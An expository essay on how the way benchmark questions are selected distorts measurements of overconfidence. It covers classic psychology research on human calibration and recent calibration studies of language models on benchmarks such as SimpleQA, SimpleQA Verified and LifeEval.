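Psychologists had argued over question selection decades earlier. In a typical experiment, people chose between two answers to a trivia question and gave their confidence, from 50% for a guess to 100% for certainty. Their confidence usually exceeded their accuracy, and many researchers took this as evidence of a bias in human thinking.

Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, argued that people can seem overconfident on a quiz because of how its questions were chosen. In their account, people who don't know an answer infer it from a clue, and their confidence reflects how often that clue gives the right answer in ordinary life. For example, when only one of two large West German cities had a football team in the top division, that city was the larger one 91% of the time, so someone relying on this clue can reasonably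 be about 91% confident. But quiz writers like surprising questions, such as whether Rome or New York is further north (Rome is). If a quiz has many questions where the usual clue fails, people with reasonable confidence will look overconfident.

In one study, 80 German students answered 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study. They also compared the populations of every pair in a random sample of 25 large cities, which made 300 questions.

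| Questions | Average confidence | Correct | Correct when 100% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, selected | 66.7% | 52.9% | 72.4% |
| Cities, randomly sampled | 70.8% | 71.7% | 90.8% |

The students were overconfident by 13.8 points on the selected general-knowledge questions, but their confidence was accurate on average across the 300 random city questions. When the researchers picked 50 of the city questions that were as hard as the general-knowledge ones, the students were overconfident on those too, so the difference didn't come from the subject matter. This is the same effect as in the example of the 100 answers, but observed in real people.

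Critics replied that hard questions cause overconfidence, however they are chosen. In *Overconfidence in Probability and Frequency Judgments*, Brenner, Koehler and colleagues (1996) cite an experiment in which people judged which of two randomly paired American states had more inhabitants. People were 75% confident in their answers, but only 68% of the answers were correct. The researchers also examined about 25 sets of results from randomly sampled questions. All five sets with accuracy of 65% or less showed overconfidence, by 7 points on average, and all four with accuracy above 78% showed underconfidence, by 5 points, a pattern called the hard-easy effect. Brenner and colleagues added that random sampling requires a defined set of questions to draw from, and that nobody can say which questions make up a field of knowledge.

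*Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* (Juslin, Winman and Olsson, 2000) argues that much of the hard-easy effect is a statistical artefact. Overconfidence is confidence minus accuracy, and difficulty is also measured by accuracy, so chance variation in accuracy affects both. Suppose people are 75% confident on two sets of questions and would be 75% accurate on each in the long run, but happen to score 70% on one and 80% on the other. The set that looks harder will show 5 points of overconfidence, and the one that looks easier 5 points of underconfidence. The ends of the confidence scale add to the effect, because if the scale starts at 50%, someone who should report 50% can only err upwards.

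In their own laboratory's data, a question set that was 10 points harder had about 6.3 points more overconfidence. After they corrected for both artefacts, the difference was 2.0 points, with a margin of error that included zero.

Juslin and colleagues then reviewed 95 results from selected questions and 35 from representative ones. Average confidence was 73% in both groups, but accuracy was 64% on the selected questions and 72% on the representative ones. Because the selected sets were harder, the researchers also compared sets with equal accuracy, about 65%. In these sets, overconfidence was 10 percentage points for selected questions and 5 for representative ones. Selection seems to explain about half of the overconfidence at that level of difficulty, and the artefacts may explain some of the rest.

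Some overconfidence remains after these corrections, especially outside two-choice questions. In *Overconfidence* (1999), Klayman, Soll and colleagues used methods designed to remove the statistical effects. They found little overconfidence on two-choice questions but a great deal when people gave a range for a number. Moore and Healy report in *The Trouble with Overconfidence* (2008) that ranges people are 90% sure of contain the right answer less than half the time. The reassuring results on two-choice questions may therefore be little guide to open questions, which offer no alternatives to choose from.

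### The hard-easy effect in language models

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in 11 models, the newest from 2025. Their average confidence was 88% and their average accuracy was 79%. The models were overconfident on logic problems from a law school admission test, but nearly all were underconfident on SciQ's science questions and on a reading test. Because these tests differ in much more than difficulty, the researchers also built LifeEval, a test that varies only difficulty.

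LifeEval gives a model a person's sex and an age the person has already reached. The model guesses the age at death and states how likely the guess is to be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. American life tables supply the true probability. Average confidence was 34.2% for the 1-year range, where the true probability was 9.6%, and 80.5% for the 20-year range, where the true probability was 92.0%.

The models' confidence changed too little with difficulty. Selection can't explain this result, because nobody chose these questions because models had failed them. Chance variation in accuracy can't explain it either, because the true probabilities come from a table instead of a sample of graded answers. For every 10 points of added difficulty, overconfidence rose by about 1.7 points in models trained to reason before answering and 7.3 points in the others. Claude Haiku 3's confidence hardly changed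 with difficulty.

A model can look overconfident on a hard benchmark because the benchmark's filter removed questions it would have got right, or because its confidence doesn't fall enough on hard questions. Only the second is a fault in the model. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) reports that reasoning models were better calibrated on two older multiple-choice tests, ARC-Challenge and MMLU, than on SimpleQA and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. This result is consistent with either explanation.

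### How the current benchmarks filtered their questions

SimpleQA kept a question only if at least one of four answers from OpenAI models was wrong. This rule distorts calibration more when a model's errors are stable, meaning that it misses the same questions on every attempt. Suppose GPT-4 is 80% sure of its answer to each of 100 candidate questions, and all four answers come from GPT-4. If it always gets the same 80 questions right and the other 20 wrong, the rule keeps only those 20, and GPT-4's accuracy on them is 0%. If every attempt at every question instead has an independent 80% chance of success, all four answers are right on about 41 questions. The rule keeps the other 59, and GPT-4 still gets 80% of new attempts at those right.

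The filter therefore creates overconfidence mainly through errors that a model makes consistently. These errors make the model look worse on SimpleQA than on the trainers' original pool of questions, whereas one-off errors do not.

Wei and colleagues tested Anthropic's models to check whether the questions were hard only for OpenAI's, and Anthropic's also did poorly. The difficulty is therefore general, but the sample could still be unusually hard, since models tend to struggle with the same questions. Selection probably doesn't fully explain the overconfidence they found. On the same questions, o1-preview's stated confidence was too high, but how often it repeated an answer roughly matched its accuracy. Selection alone should have made both measures too high, unless answer frequency would have understated the model's accuracy on ordinary questions.

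Haas and colleagues used the errors of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to choose among similar questions for SimpleQA Verified. Finally, they dropped 73 of the remaining 1,073 questions because all three models had answered them correctly. This lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score from 58.4% to 55.6%. Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted nearly every question, so its F-score is close to its accuracy, and the drop implies that it had answered about 71 of the 73 correctly.

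This last step probably affects calibration only slightly. If Gemini 2.5 Pro had been calibrated on the 1,073 questions and 97% sure of the 73 answers, removing them would leave it calibrated. If it had been only 70% sure of them, it would appear overconfident by about 2 points on the final set. The earlier preference for questions that all three models had missed could have a larger effect, because it was a much stricter test of difficulty.

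The filters also changed some comparisons between models. The table gives F-scores on both versions, with the SimpleQA figures calculated from the differences Haas and colleagues report.

| Model | SimpleQA | SimpleQA Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.1 | 55.6 |
| o3 | 50.0 | 51.9 |
| GPT-4o | 38.4 | 34.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 32.3 | 28.3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 31.9 | 33.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.1 | 18.7 |
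| o4-mini | 20.5 | 23.4 |

GPT-4o, which was used as a filter, fell by 3.5 points. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 fell by more, although the Claude model used as a filter was an earlier one. As a result, DeepSeek R1 overtook Claude Opus 4, and o4-mini overtook Claude Sonnet 4. Models from the same company may share training data and therefore errors. But Gemini 2.5 Pro lost no points, even though Gemini 2.0 Flash was also used as a filter. Haas and colleagues also corrected answers and changed the mix of topics, so filtering may not be the only cause of the drops.

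Jackson and colleagues filtered AA-Omniscience with models from many companies. The filter is therefore less likely to single out one company, but it also removes questions that are easy for most models. They warn that their division of models into more and less reliable groups may not hold for easier or harder questions.

A net score of 0 has no special meaning outside the chosen questions. GPT-5 had a net score of about −10 on the original 6,000 questions. Adding 1,000 questions that GPT-5 answered correctly would have raised its score to about +6, and it would have been right more often than wrong. Its hallucination rate would have stayed at 81%, because that measure excludes correct answers.

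### What survives the selection

The most reliable results from a filtered benchmark are comparisons between models on the same questions, provided that the filter used neither model nor a close relative of either. If one of two such models is more accurate and its confidence also matches its accuracy better, the filtering is unlikely to have caused the difference. Small gaps are less certain evidence, because models differ in the proportion of their errors that they share with the filter.

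The absolute size of a model's overconfidence depends on which questions it is asked. A model that is 20 points overconfident on SimpleQA may be overconfident by a different amount, or even underconfident, on the questions people ordinarily ask it.

Researchers could correct for selection if they kept the rejected questions. In the example of the 100 answers, counting each of the 40 remaining right answers twice restores the accuracy of 80%. The objection from Brenner and colleagues, that no one can define the population of questions, is weaker for a company that runs a chatbot, because the population is whatever its users ask and the company can sample it at random. Finding reference answers would take the most work, because nobody wrote these questions to be easy to grade.

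*GRACE* (2025) instead compares models with people. Each question is a series of clues, starting with the hardest, and the score reflects how early a model answers correctly and how confident it is, compared with how early people can answer. The penalty is largest when a model is confidently wrong and people don't know the answer, because users are then easiest to mislead. But writers revised the clues after seeing which ones made models fail, while keeping the questions answerable by people, so the comparison is biased against the models.

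### Easy and memorised questions

The opposite kind of selection can hide poor calibration. Suppose a model has memorised the correct answers to 900 of 1,000 questions and gives them with 100% confidence. It answers each of the other 100 with 80% confidence and gets 50 right.

| Questions | Average confidence | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 unfamiliar ones | 80% | 50% | 0.50 |
| All 1,000 | 98% | 95% | 0.97 |

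On the whole set, the model looks almost perfectly calibrated, and its confidence seems to separate right answers from wrong ones very well. But on the unfamiliar questions, it is 30 points overconfident, and its confidence does not distinguish them at all. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* similarly concludes from its results that overconfidence is hard to detect when accuracy is nearly perfect.

It is hard to tell which questions a model has memorised. Michael and colleagues note that models may have seen the life tables behind LifeEval in training, and are even more likely to have seen the answers to public datasets such as SciQ. Yet most models were underconfident on SciQ, so familiar material doesn't always make models overconfident. It can still raise accuracy, which leaves few errors to study.

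When creating SimpleQA Verified, Haas and colleagues removed 809 questions because the websites cited for them had restricted how AI companies may use their pages. Removing them raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score from 54.4% to 55.0%, which implies that it had scored about 53% on those questions. This suggests that access to the cited page made little difference on average, perhaps because the same facts appear elsewhere or because the restrictions came after training.

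Overlapping questions are a separate problem. SimpleQA includes 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded. A model that knows little about the subject may fail nearly all of them with similar confidence, so they provide much less evidence than 119 unrelated questions. Haas and colleagues removed 38% of the dataset because questions shared a source or closely resembled each other. Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score barely changed, from 55.1% to 54.4%, but overlap can still make the calculated margin of error too small.

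### Long answers and long tasks

Short factual questions have one answer to grade, whereas a long reply may contain dozens of claims. Wei and colleagues leave open whether a model that gives accurate short answers also writes accurate long ones. Uncertainty methods for long answers also need to score each claim separately. If a reply contains 20 independent claims and each has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all are true is only 36%. A single score of 36% would be accurate, but it wouldn't tell the reader which claim to check. A benchmark with one-word answers can't test whether a method scores individual claims correctly.

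*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) tested models on tasks that agents carry out over many steps, asking them to estimate whether an agent's changes to a program would work. Before the agent started, three models all made the same prediction, success or failure, on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. Agreement between models can be a sign of reliability on factual questions, but it was badly misleading here. The low figure also suggests that the agents failed most of the tasks, so the choice of hard tasks may have made the models look more overconfident.

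The models' estimates depended heavily on how the researchers asked. In one case, a model reviewed a finished change to a program and gave it an 85% chance of success. When prompted to look for faults, it found that another part of the program would still leave out the new information, and its estimate fell to 25%. The change did fail. For some models, this prompt helped separate good changes from bad ones. In another case, it only lowered all the estimates, and a simple rescaling of the original numbers worked better.

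### Conversations and specialist fields

In a conversation, a model's confidence can depend on who appears to have given the answer. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) presented answers either as the model's own or as the user's. On an open-ended version of MMLU, confidence was up to 19.6% higher, and calibration error up to 18.1% higher, when the answer appeared to be the model's own. The same pattern appeared on school maths problems and questions about common misconceptions. Calibration measured on a model's own answers may therefore not apply when a user asks it to check a claim.

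Results also vary between fields. On AA-Omniscience, the top models in the six subject areas came from three companies, so the best model overall may not be the best for law or medicine. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) tested models on a graduate economics exam and compared how difficult they rated each problem with how often they solved it. The models recognised the hardest problems, but otherwise their ratings had little relation to their success. Adding a misleading detail to the problems hurt performance most on those the models had rated as easy.

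*ConfidenceBench* found that two of its 15 models had better Brier scores than a human tester. However, its makers caution that 200 English multiple-choice questions may not represent other languages, specialist subjects or longer conversations. One tester is also too few to show how models compare with people in general.

### Models that can search

Models with search tools answer nearly all of SimpleQA Verified correctly, so closed-book results are little help in predicting how often these models will get simple facts wrong. Closed-book tests also don't measure how well a model judges whether a page is reliable and whether it answers the question, which is the main task left for a model that can search.

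Closed-book confidence is still useful for deciding when to search. Jackson and colleagues point out that a badly calibrated model may look up facts it could have recalled correctly and fail to look up those it couldn't. A benchmark could test this by letting a model choose whether to search and applying a small score penalty for each search. An ideal model would search only when the expected gain in accuracy exceeded the penalty. That gain depends on both how well the search works and how likely the model is to answer correctly without it.

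### Uncertainty expressed in words

Chatbots usually express uncertainty in phrases such as "I think" or "it may have been" rather than as percentages, and most factual benchmarks give no credit for these phrases. Under the SimpleQA Verified instructions, "most people would say Malia and Sasha, but I'm not sure" is a correct answer to a question about Barack Obama's children, while "It's possible you may mean Betsy and Olivia" is incorrect. The grades would be the same without the hedges, so a model that hedges its doubtful answers scores no better than one that states everything as fact.

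Even studies of calibration can lose information about a model's uncertainty. Michael and colleagues left out 54 replies in which a model wrote something like "maybe" or "I'm not sure", because they had no rule for scoring them. These could be among the cases where a model best recognised its uncertainty. The percentages that models give are also coarse. On LifeEval, 91% of the confidences from models not trained to reason were multiples of 5, compared with 61% from the reasoning models.

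The text that models write while deciding whether they can answer a question may hold information that their final yes or no omits. Moran and Whiting trained a simple classifier on surface features of this text, and on three of six benchmarks it predicted success better than the models' yes or no did. To find out whether hedges help readers, though, researchers would need to show people the replies with and without hedges and measure how often they accept wrong answers and reject right ones.
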